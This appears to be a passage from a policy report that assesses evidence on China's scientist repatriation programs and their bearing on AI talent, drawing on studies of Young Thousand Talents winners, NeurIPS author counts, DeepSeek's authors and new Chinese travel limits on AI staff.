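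Matching on doctorates and early publications removes the obvious differences between the two groups, but the selection panel also had interviews and letters about the candidates. It may have picked people with excellent unpublished results who would have outperformed their peers anywhere, which would make the award look more effective than it was. The comparison also leaves out peers who took jobs in industry, because the peers had to stay in academia. Inside Higher Ed describes the recruits as 339 people who had spent at least five years doing research in China, which suggests that those who left sooner are missing too.

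### Three lean years

In *Bootstrapping Science?*, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) studied the same program and found a smaller effect. They estimated each scientist's likelihood of joining the program from field, career stage and five years of publications, then paired each winner with the non-winner whose estimated likelihood was closest. The two groups' output moved in parallel before the award. Afterwards, the winners published less than the non-winners for about three years, then about 13.5 per cent more in the fourth to sixth years. The net effect over the six years was about zero.

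Ash and colleagues think the dip mostly reflects the disruption of moving, because a new professor has to find students, funding and collaborators before producing much. Inside Higher Ed also reports that some winners had trouble fitting back into Chinese academia and that their output slowed. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024), written for CSET, cites a bleaker result from a student thesis completed in 2022, which found that winners' publications fell by 30 per cent after they returned. The thesis could cover only a few years after the most recent winners' return, so much of that drop may be the same temporary loss.

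Shi's team and Ash's team both studied people who won the award between 2011 and 2013, so they probably disagree because they chose different comparison groups. Shi's team compared winners with scientists who were still abroad. Ash's team compared them with people who had a Chinese surname, a doctorate, research experience overseas and an estimated age between 23 and 43. That group could include people who had already returned to China without the award and had access to Chinese funding and students. If so, the two results are compatible. Moving to China probably raised a young scientist's output compared with staying abroad as a postdoc, and the award added less for someone who would have moved anyway.

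Both teams found the same change in the winners' role. In Ash and colleagues' data, the share of last-authored papers rose and the share of first-authored papers fell. Winners also began publishing with more first-year researchers, presumably their own doctoral students. The award had a larger benefit for younger winners and those with a foreign doctorate. About 39 per cent of winners had earned their doctorate in China, and most of them had gone abroad only as postdocs.

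### What colleagues gain

If winners add little over six years, the case for the program depends on benefits to the people around them. The largest estimates of these benefits come from a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, which SCCEI summarizes. Its data cover more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 by over 1.2 million scholars in the world's most selective chemistry, physics and life sciences journals, plus several general science journals. The data exclude computer science journals, so a machine learning paper would appear only if a general science journal published it.

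One study counted as a returnee anyone with a Chinese name whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. It found nearly 10,000 returnees between 2004 and 2022, more than half of them from the United States. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers with at least one author based in China rose from about 4 to 27 per cent, and to nearly half in chemistry.

Counting returnees by name introduces errors. A scientist born in California to Chinese parents who takes a job in Shanghai counts as a returnee. Many researchers also share a name, which makes it hard to tell whose papers are whose. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, tried to link American doctoral graduates to their later papers. For East Asian names, only about 6 per cent of the candidate links found by name alone were correct, so they had to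 build a statistical model to identify the right ones. The steep rise in yearly returns may also be overstated. Scientists are counted only if they publish in an elite journal from abroad and then again from China. As Chinese universities improved, a larger share of returnees would have published in an elite journal after moving back.

Ru and colleagues tested whether returnees help the people they work with by studying scientists in China who published with a returnee for the first time. They included only scientists who already had coauthors outside China, because a first foreign contact might be valuable whoever it is. A citation-based score of these scientists' work rose by about 8 per cent in the year of the first joint paper and was about 15 per cent higher three years later. The later gain is more convincing, because part of the first year's gain may come from the joint paper itself.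 However, a local scientist whose career is advancing quickly is also more likely to attract a returnee as a collaborator.

Returnees could be passing on specialist skills, contacts or a sense of what editors at elite journals want. Consistent with this, Cao, Baas and colleagues (2019) found in *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* that returnees were instrumental in connecting China to the global research network.

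Ru and colleagues also studied local scientists who had never published with a returnee or a foreign coauthor. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a gain of about 17 per cent in the quality of these scientists' work, and a smaller gain across all local scientists. The 17 per cent figure is hard to accept as an effect of the returnee, because it would mean that working near a returnee helps about as much as working with one. They adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but a university that is improving quickly will both attract returnees and publish better papers.

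Ash and colleagues tracked 751 departments before and after their first YTT winner arrived, counting all the researchers in one broad field at one university as a department. At first, the arrival seemed to raise each colleague's number of papers in the top tenth of journals by about 4 per cent. Once they allowed each university and each subfield to follow its own trend, the gain fell to 0.4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They still found about 0.1 extra papers a year for each colleague, on an average of 3.4, but no detectable change in citations.

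Even that small gain is fragile. In December 2021, an earlier abstract of the study, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021), reported that the winners' colleagues produced about 2 per cent less after an arrival. Seven months later the estimate was positive. In slides with the same title, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2024) also divide credit for each paper among its coauthors, which reduces the gain to about 0.02 papers a year per colleague. That is about four papers a year in a department of median size, which has 188 researchers.

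Winners with a foreign doctorate raised their colleagues' output by about 0.15 papers a year, while winners with a Chinese doctorate barely raised it. Since all winners brought money and prestige, Ash and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge the foreign-trained winners had acquired. They also found no sign that colleagues' papers became more likely to have grant funding. The slides describe good departments getting bigger and conclude that the program was not a "trend shifter" for Chinese science. Much of the program's apparent effect at one university may come from strong researchers gathering there instead of elsewhere in China.

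### Chemistry and the life sciences

Ru and colleagues' results differ sharply by field. Returning chemists outperformed similarly qualified peers who had stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind comparable peers. Returning physicists did better than Chinese peers in America but worse than non-Chinese ones. Chemistry was also where China increasingly attracted the stronger scientists. Between 2003 and 2022, Chinese scientists in the United States who ranked in the top half for citations became more likely to return relative to those in the bottom half, by about 5 percentage points in chemistry and about 3 across all the fields studied. The gains for local colleagues were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences.

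Shi, Liu and Wang, however, found that YTT winners outperformed peers abroad in the life sciences as well as in chemistry. The winners had generous start-up grants, and both fields need expensive equipment and large teams. Ru and colleagues included all returnees, most of whom probably had less funding. Shi's team also counted papers, while Ru's scored citations, and a well-funded biologist can publish many papers without being cited as often as a peer abroad.

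Ru and colleagues suggest that some research environments in China make better use of returnees' expertise than others, though they did not test this. If they are right, a repatriation program will help most in fields where the country is already strong, and we shouldn't expect an average across the sciences to apply to AI.

### China's most senior scientists

Cong Cao, a social scientist at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, and two colleagues have examined the careers of 3,534 members of Chinese academies. By 2023, more than 82 per cent of the elite scientists in the country's two main academies had earned their highest degree in China, according to *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026). The proportion of new members with degrees from top American and British universities began to decline in the 1980s. When Cao, who also co-wrote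 the 2019 study of returnees, started investigating China's scientific elite, he expected to find more and more returnees in it, as we might if they had transformed Chinese science.

Scientists with Chinese doctorates may still have worked abroad. About three quarters of academy members had done full-time research overseas, perhaps often as postdocs, like many of the YTT winners. Cao and his colleagues also found that scientists who had worked in both China and the United States were more likely to reach middle or senior posts at Chinese universities. However, foreign experience did not lead to a larger share of academy seats.

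Membership in the academies is an imperfect measure of scientific influence. Udesky cites a 2018 study that found that sharing a home town with a selection committee member raised a candidate's chance of election by 39 per cent, and that members with such a connection were half as likely as other members to have a high-impact publication. Election also tends to come late in a career. The average YTT winner was about 35 at the time of the award, so even the first cohort would have been only in their late forties in 2023. Academy membership is therefore weak evidence so far of what this generation of returnees will achieve.

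Academicians also tend to become university leaders in China, so the people who decide how to treat returnees are now mostly home-trained. Gi-Wook Shin, a sociologist at Stanford, told Udesky that his former students who returned about a decade ago had to publish in leading Western journals to be promoted. In the past five to seven years they have faced pressure to publish in Chinese, and political criticism if they don't. Simon Marginson of the University of Bristol said they must do both, which "doubles the workload". Papers in Chinese journals would not appear in Ru and colleagues' data, so this pressure could make returnees look less productive than they are.

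### The case for leaving scientists abroad

Hannas, Chang and Chou doubt that China gains by bringing its best scientists home. They point out that the strongest are the least likely to return, and that some returnees become less productive. Above all, they argue that scientists who stay abroad can already give China much of what it wants. Chinese officials describe this as having "dual bases", one abroad and one at home. Since 1994 Beijing has subsidized short working visits by Chinese scholars based overseas, and a 2001 circular encouraged them to serve the country "by multiple means". Hannas and colleagues believe the government first tried to reduce the damage from brain drain and ended up with an arrangement it is in no hurry to end.

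Their main example is Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of solids who moved to Tsinghua University in January 2024 after about 40 years abroad. Gao worked at Stanford, at a Max Planck institute in Germany, at Brown and in Singapore. While in Germany, he was also "overseas director" of a materials laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdocs, more than 20 of whom went back to China and became prominent researchers. According to his Chinese Academy of Sciences biography, he worked in China for more than two months a year before he moved.

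By the time Gao returned, China had been benefiting from his work for two decades. This is persuasive about Gao, but Hannas and colleagues chose him because he fits their argument, and they call for broader research into how typical he is. They would also need to show that Gao would have contributed less from Beijing. That is easy to believe of the 1990s, when a Chinese laboratory could not have offered him what Stanford did, but harder now that China produces almost half of the chemistry papers in elite journals. The arrangement also depended on American universities and agencies tolerating second appointments in China, which the US government began to investigate after 2018.

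The argument may apply better to training than to research. A professor at Brown who trains 20 future Chinese professors may do more for Chinese science than they would at Tsinghua, because an American laboratory gives the trainees something they cannot get at home. But China benefits only if the trainees go back, so even the best case for leaving senior scientists abroad depends on younger ones returning.

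### What the United States loses

Shvadron and colleagues tracked moves abroad by people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019. They linked about 800,000 graduates to their later papers, kept the 528,434 with at least five linked papers, and inferred where they lived from the affiliations on those papers. They generally counted a move only if most of a person's papers came from abroad in each of two consecutive years.

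About 10 per cent of these graduates left the United States within five years and about 25 per cent within 15, although foreign nationals make up nearly half of the trainees. After adjusting for the growing share of foreign students, these rates have been stable for decades. A growing share of those who leave go to Asia, and China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s. Among people who graduated between 2015 and 2019 and left within five years, about half went to Asia, and 40 per cent of those moving to East and South Asia went to China. China therefore received roughly a fifth of early departures, or about 2 per cent of all the graduates in the sample.

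Overall stay rates can hold steady while those for particular nationalities change. According to SCCEI, more than 90 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. The figure for more recent graduates is about 83 per cent, so the proportion leaving has roughly doubled.

The paper's abstract describes departure rates as higher in AI, but the gap is modest. Between 20 and 30 per cent of people with AI-related doctorates left within 15 years, in line with the overall average of 25 per cent. The rate was below 20 per cent in biotechnology and almost a third in quantum science. The AI figure covers people who graduated in 2009 or earlier, before the field's current boom, because the rate takes 15 years to measure. We can't infer from it how likely today's machine learning graduates are to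 leave.

Shvadron and colleagues then used patents, which often cite scientific papers, to find out which countries benefit from the graduates' research. They counted which countries' patent owners cited the work of graduates who emigrated. American patent owners made about 70 per cent of the citations to papers these graduates wrote before leaving, and about 50 per cent of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The share from the country they had moved to rose from about 2 to 10 per cent.

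If patents cite a scientist's work 100 times both before and after the move, American-owned patents account for 20 fewer of the later citations, patents owned in the destination country account for eight more, and those owned in third countries account for 12 more. Shvadron and colleagues interpret the 20-point drop as a rough measure of how much American companies' use of research depends on the scientist being nearby. American-owned patents still account for as many citations as those of all other countries combined, because American companies are unusually good at turning research into products, wherever it was done.

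These figures are also some evidence against the argument that China benefits from scientists who stay abroad. If the graduates had been passing their findings home before they moved, we might expect companies there to have been using the research already, and the 2 per cent share suggests that they rarely were. But the figure covers all destination countries, not just China, and patent citations don't capture the influence of lectures, advice or former students, so they would hardly show Gao Huajian's influence on Chinese mechanics.

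Over their first five years, graduates who stayed in the United States published 2.5 per cent more papers than those who left and received 10.4 per cent more patent citations per paper. The stayers may have been better scientists to begin with, or working in America may have helped them. Shvadron and colleagues cannot rule out either explanation.

Departures may be only a small part of what the United States gains or loses from China's rise. In *The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge*, Ku and Mu (2025) studied how China's growing research strength affected universities around the world between 1980 and 2020. They found that it helped universities in chemistry, engineering and materials science and hurt them in the clinical and life sciences. Their estimates cover all Chinese research, most of which has nothing to do with returnees. Still, they make it hard to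 treat every scientist who goes home as an equal loss to the country they leave.

### What carries over to AI

Hardly any of this evidence comes from computer science, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the YTT winners' publications. Most of it comes from universities, and VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* notes that research on skilled returnees has concentrated on academic scientists and entrepreneurs. Companies, however, build most of the leading AI models and employ many of the people who understand them.

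The main lesson from Shi, Liu and Wang is that returnees did better because they got money and people. At the frontier of AI, computing power matters at least as much as either. A YTT research grant of up to 3 million yuan can equip a young chemist, but it would pay for only a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a leading model. An AI professor could use the same grant to study smaller models, new algorithms or safety methods, and to train students whom companies will later hire. To work on frontier models, the returnee would need the resources of a company or a very large state-backed institute. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to lead a consortium in Beijing working on artificial general intelligence, got far more than a standard award for young scientists, so his case is weak evidence of what the ordinary programs can do.

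The benefit to close collaborators probably carries over to AI better than the other results. If chemists in China learned things from returnees that they could not easily get from journals, AI researchers should too, since chemists often publish their methods and AI companies publish less about how they train their best models. Someone who has worked on a large training run knows which approaches failed, and colleagues may save months of expensive experiments by asking. We should expect this effect to be concentrated in the returnee's own team, since a company has good reason to keep what it learns from competitors.

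A three-year dip in output would do more harm in AI than in chemistry, because AI methods change quickly and a researcher who spends three years getting established may find that their research problem is no longer current. But the dip may be much shorter for someone who joins an existing AI company, because they don't have to build a laboratory or recruit students.

Publication records are a poor measure of what returning AI researchers contribute. A researcher who leaves a Californian AI company for one in Beijing may stop publishing just as the new employer's models start to improve. Shvadron and colleagues could not detect such a move if the person had published fewer than five papers, or published nothing after it. Ash and colleagues count a year without a paper as zero, so the same researcher would appear unproductive in their data.

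## Where do leading AI researchers work, and how much of the change comes from return?

Counts of leading AI researchers have the same weakness as the studies of returnees' output, because both start from published papers. Most of these counts use the author lists of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious academic meeting in AI. In 2025 it received more than 21,000 papers and accepted about a quarter. Its authors are a reasonable sample of the people doing strong academic research, but a less reliable sample of the people who build frontier models, many of whom publish little.

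MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, counted NeurIPS authors for 2019 and 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang repeated the count for 2025 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026).

### The 2025 count

NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang used AI tools to look up the education and workplaces of about 40 per cent of these authors. The sample was 10,280 people, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarizes an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post. Origin again means the country of a person's undergraduate degree.

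| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) makes its own count for the same conference, with similar results. It covers 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors, of whom 37 per cent were in China and 32 per cent in the United States. Its retention figure for China, 68 per cent, is almost the same as Carnegie's, but its share of Chinese-origin authors is smaller, at 51 per cent against 57. Both counts follow MacroPolo's method, so they would share any flaw in it.

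The 2022 figures are less certain because the sample was much smaller. If it was about the size of MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 people, its shares could be off by about four points either way. Published shares for 2022 also differ by up to four points. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China. The shifts since 2022, of 12 points for one country and 13 for the other, are too large to be sampling noise.

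A group's share of authors can fall without researchers leaving, because the conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The number of US-based authors would have risen as long as the total number of authors grew by more than about 36 per cent. Chinese-origin researchers abroad fell from about 20 per cent of all authors to 18 per cent, but 18 per cent of the larger conference is many more people.

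China's lead also depends on how selective the count is. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio is about 1.2 to one. A count limited to people who can train a frontier model might well put the United States ahead, but nobody has published one.

### What "30 to 1" means

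Ma and Yang also report that the balance of talent between the United States and China in 2025 was 30 to 1 in favour of the United States, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. News reports described this balance as movement between the countries. A summary of the New York Times story has one researcher moving to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, and Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes a "reverse move from the United States to China".

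For every 30 authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree who work in the United States, one author with an American undergraduate degree works in China. The ratio describes where people work at one moment, so it doesn't show how many moved in 2025. It also leaves out returnees with Chinese undergraduate degrees. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and went home counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, and so appears on neither side. If the same person had taken a bachelor's degree in Pittsburgh, they would count as an American working in China.

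Applying the Carnegie share to the sample gives about 3,500 authors working in the United States. The Economist estimates that roughly 35 per cent of authors at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree, which would be about 1,200 people. The smaller group would be one thirtieth of that, or about 40 people. Ten more Americans in Beijing would lower the ratio to about 24 to 1, so the fall from 46 to 30 since 2022 may not mean much.

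Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China, but these figures are also stocks. About 1,340 people in the sample (13 per cent) have American undergraduate degrees. Subtracting them from the 3,500 who work in the United States gives roughly 2,200, which matches the reported gain after allowing for rounding. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,700. The United States therefore employs far more of these researchers than its colleges educated, as a result of decades of migration. A country could show a large net gain on this measure even in a year when more researchers left than arrived.

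Chinese researchers have become more important to American AI even as a larger proportion of them stay in China. Among authors working in the United States, the share with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The United States can still have a shrinking share of the world's Chinese-origin authors because their total number has grown so much.

### Where China's 13 points came from

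China's share of workplaces can rise because more of the world's AI researchers come from China, or because a larger proportion of those who come from China work there. We can separate the two with the Carnegie figures. In 2022, 57 per cent of a Chinese-origin group that made up 46 per cent of all authors worked in China, and 0.57 × 46 is 26.2 per cent of all authors. In 2025 the same calculation is 0.69 × 57, or 39.3 per cent. The difference is 13.1 points, and it has three parts:

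- If only the Chinese-origin share had grown, by 11 points, China would have gained 11 × 0.57 = 6.3 points.
- If only retention had risen, by 12 points, China would have gained 46 × 0.12 = 5.5 points.
- The remaining 11 × 0.12 = 1.3 points come from the two together, because the additional Chinese-origin authors also stayed at the higher rate.

The published inputs are whole percentages, so each of the larger parts could be off by half a point or so. The exact rise in China's share was 13.5 points, from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The extra 0.4 points is mostly a small increase in people from other countries. They account for roughly 3 per cent of authors working in China, whereas around 30 per cent of US-based authors come from neither the United States nor China.

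Almost half of China's gain therefore had nothing to do with where Chinese researchers chose to live. According to 凤凰网, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against about 500,000 in the United States. The number of researchers who publish at NeurIPS also depends on factors that have little to do with talent or migration. For example, The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion.

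Researchers have also moved into NeurIPS from neighbouring fields. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, a 2026 paper, tracked 4,181 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. Between 2015–20 and 2021–26, the share of their work in the field's own conferences, workshops and journals fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose by almost as much. A researcher in Shanghai who switches conferences adds to China's NeurIPS total without moving. This would raise China's share only if the newcomers were more often Chinese than the existing authors, and the paper's results don't show whether they were.

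A repatriation program could show up in the retention part, but the measure counts researchers who never left China the same way as those who returned after years abroad. Ma and Yang attribute the rise to China's booming AI industry, which makes it easier for graduates to find jobs there, and to tighter US visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Ma described the shift as a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and gave the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples of the pull. Both causes mainly affect people who have not yet left China.

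### How many are returnees?

The Economist's interactive version reports that by 2025 three fifths of these researchers continued their studies in China after their first degree. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* applies this figure to people with Chinese undergraduate degrees, which is also the natural reading, so roughly two fifths must have studied abroad. Of the Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 per cent had returned by 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019.

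Of every 100 Chinese-origin authors, about 40 studied abroad, and 11 of those returned. In total, 68 of the 100 work in China, so about one in six of those 68 is a returnee. The other 57 must come from the 60 who continued their studies in China, which would mean that 95 per cent of that group works there. That share is high but believable, because many of them are still students. Digital Science classes 47 per cent of China's active AI researchers as students, against about 30 per cent in the West.

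We can apply the same arithmetic to 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37 per cent of Chinese-origin authors were at Chinese institutions that year. If 95 per cent of home-trained authors worked in China then too, and 12 per cent of the foreign-trained had returned, about 70 of every 100 Chinese-origin authors must have studied abroad.

| Of every 100 Chinese-origin authors (estimates) | 2019 | 2025 |
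|---|---|---|
| Studied on in China and work there | 29 | 57 |
| Studied abroad and returned | 8 | 11 |
| All working in China | 37 | 68 |

The rate of return more than doubled, but the number of returnees per 100 authors rose only from 8 to 11 because far fewer people went abroad. Of the 31 additional authors per 100 who work in China, about 28 did their graduate study there. On this estimate, return explains roughly a tenth of the rise in retention. It explains a smaller part of the rise in China's share of the world's authors, much of which comes from growth in the Chinese-origin group.

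The estimate of 11 returnees could be too high or too low. Some authors went straight from a bachelor's degree into a job, so fewer than 40 may have studied abroad. The 40 also include doctoral students who are still abroad, while the 28 per cent may apply only to people who have finished. Either error would make the true number lower than 11. But the estimate misses anyone who earned a doctorate in China, worked abroad and then came home, as many YTT winners did. A doctorate from Hong Kong could count as either domestic or foreign.

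An independent dataset suggests that the share could be higher. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, based on an analysis by the China Research Collective, covers 10,969 researchers who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of those with a Chinese doctorate, 79 per cent now work in China. If that rate held for home-trained NeurIPS authors, returnees would have to make up about 30 per cent of the Chinese-origin authors in China to bring the total to 68. But the 79 per cent covers only people with doctorates, and including current students, who are in China by definition, would raise it.

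The Atlas also finds that Chinese researchers who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. Recent cohorts are far larger, with 1,480 people in the class of 2025 compared with 164 in the class of 2015, and most of those abroad have not yet reached that stage. Returns could therefore rise substantially in the 2030s even if each researcher's chance of returning stays the same.

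About 51 per cent of authors at NeurIPS 2025 had Chinese origins, and about 11 per cent of that group were returnees, or 5.7 per cent of all authors. If state programs caused a quarter of these returns, as Italy's tax break seems to have done, they would account for about 1.4 of the 37 points in China's share. If they caused almost two thirds, the ceiling from the study of Chinese mathematics departments, they would account for about 3.7 points.

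Neither number explains much of the rise from 11 per cent in 2019 to 37 per cent. The higher one could still affect which country leads, because China is only five points ahead in The Economist's count and a researcher who moves between the two countries lowers one country's share and raises the other's. But the higher number is right only if every returnee had an offer from a program and would otherwise have worked in the United States. Many had no award, and others would have worked in Europe or Singapore.

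### Following the people who left

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had gone, which avoids comparing different groups of authors from two conferences. Of the 675 researchers in the sample, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

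Ten departures in six years is a little under 2 per cent a year. With a sample of 100, the true six-year departure rate could plausibly be between 5 and 17 per cent, but even 17 per cent would be far from an exodus. Of the 87, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. Many had moved from universities to the private sector since 2019.

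This seems to conflict with The Economist's finding that 28 per cent of foreign-trained Chinese authors had returned, but the two samples cover different groups. Everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was already working or studying in the United States in 2019, so it excludes people who had gone home earlier, people who studied in Europe or Australia, and anyone who arrived after 2019, including students who went home as soon as they finished. The Economist's figure may also be inflated, because it covers only people who published at NeurIPS in 2025. A returnee who becomes a professor in China has good reason to keep publishing at NeurIPS, while a classmate who joins a secretive American company may drop out of the data.

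The follow-up is the better evidence on whether established Chinese AI researchers are leaving the United States, and most are not. It provides little evidence about the next generation, which worries Sheehan and Zhuang more because a larger share of talented Chinese students now seems to stay in China for graduate school. They list visa delays, border searches of electronic devices and the effect of the federal investigations among the reasons Chinese researchers had to leave or not to come. American universities have also turned some applicants away. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students last year, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

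### Who built DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful test because it is a Chinese company with models near the frontier, and it names the researchers on its papers. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers on its seven main papers, up to the April 2026 paper describing its V4 model. They could trace the affiliations of 271, of whom 145 (53.5 per cent) had never had an affiliation outside China. The proportion had been 55.2 per cent a year earlier, when the study covered 223 authors and five papers.

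Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. If these are the 126 traced authors who had ever had an affiliation elsewhere, nearly 90 of them now work in China after time abroad, which is nearly two fifths of the traced authors there. This is far more than one in six, mostly because Johnston and Zegart count any foreign affiliation, including a visiting post or time at a foreign company, while The Economist's figures count only graduate degrees. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Yet only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

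Time abroad seems to be associated with greater influence. The 80 authors who had ever had an American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, the highest of any group in the study. The comparison is a little unfair to researchers trained at home, since those with American affiliations may be older, and papers written with well-known American colleagues attract more citations. Johnston and Zegart also found that the authors' median citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but much of that increase came from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers.

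Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, but we can't estimate from their data how many do. They started from the author list of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which would rarely include people who trained in the United States and stayed there. The 70.3 per cent is therefore not a rate of return for Chinese researchers in general. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people in the United States and found that 87 per cent had stayed. The DeepSeek figures are much better evidence for Johnston and Zegart's other conclusion, that China can now produce people able to build strong models without sending them abroad.

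### Companies and state programs

Yang Zhilin is probably the best-known returnee in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. They write that he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, among the strongest with freely available weights. They mention no state program. He may have received public support that they did not look for, but a YTT-sized grant would have been tiny compared with what investors put in.

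Of the ten people who returned, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. The professors are the most likely to have received a state award, because universities apply for the awards on their recruits' behalf, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not check whether they had.

There is no public count of the researchers who returned in 2025 and 2026 by type of employer, so we can't say what proportion joined companies. Some returnees have joined companies and others universities. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a report from NeurIPS 2025, gives Yang and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at the Chinese technology company Tencent, as examples of researchers who returned to industry. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sponsored the conference and had a recruiting booth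 there. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in 2026. Most of them do not work on AI. Its latest example, Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control, joined Zhejiang University.

The two routes can also overlap. Qiming recruits in industrial fields, and a company may be able to nominate someone it has already hired. A researcher who appears to have been drawn home by a company could also be receiving an award without outsiders knowing, because Beijing publishes no list of Qiming winners. The ministry could then count that person as a success.

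Company pay probably matters more than state money to the most sought-after people. The Economist describes salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) under the state's Qiming program, plus research grants and help with housing. According to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*, one Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, and ByteDance has been giving its AI staff special stock options to keep them. Early-career researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies.

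### Limits on leaving

Beijing has also begun to control researchers' travel to keep them in China. Government agencies now require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission, according to a longer version of the report in The Edge Singapore. Semafor compared the new limits to those on academics and nuclear scientists.

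The limits tightened over the summer, after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country while investigating the sale, and later ordered Meta to undo it. In September 2026, new national rules allowed exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, agencies told some executives of AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarizing Bloomberg, reports that officials plan to add more people to the list.

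None of this can explain the 2025 figures. According to InternetUA, the approval rule dates from the start of 2026, the month after NeurIPS 2025. The rule will complicate later counts, because a rise in retention could reflect people who wanted to leave but couldn't.

Restrictions on leaving China could easily reduce returns, because they make the government's repatriation funding less attractive to anyone who values being able to leave. A scientist in California who might have tried a job in Beijing for two years now has to consider whether they and their children could leave again. Bloomberg suggested that engineers in China with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Semafor noted that the restrictions could also undercut Chinese companies' own efforts to keep their engineers.

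### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its NeurIPS authors, the second-highest rate in the Carnegie count. The United States keeps 89 per cent, China 69 per cent and Europe 60 per cent. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) rose from 15th to third among the institutions that produce the most top AI talent, and Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) put South Korea fourth among countries.

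These gains came before South Korea's new repatriation schemes could have had any effect. The ministry's plan to bring home 20 AI experts does not start until 2027, and Brain to Korea has only just chosen its first researchers. South Korea seems to have gained by training people at home and keeping them, as China did on a much larger scale. Twenty recruits could still make a difference in a small country, especially if they have experience with large training runs, but they would barely change a count like this one.

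The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the ranking of institutions, and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Their rise shows where good researchers study and work, and Singapore could climb by hiring foreigners even if no Singaporeans returned. Two leading European institutions, ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, dropped out of the ranking, but Europe became slightly more attractive as a place for top researchers to work.

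### What conference papers miss

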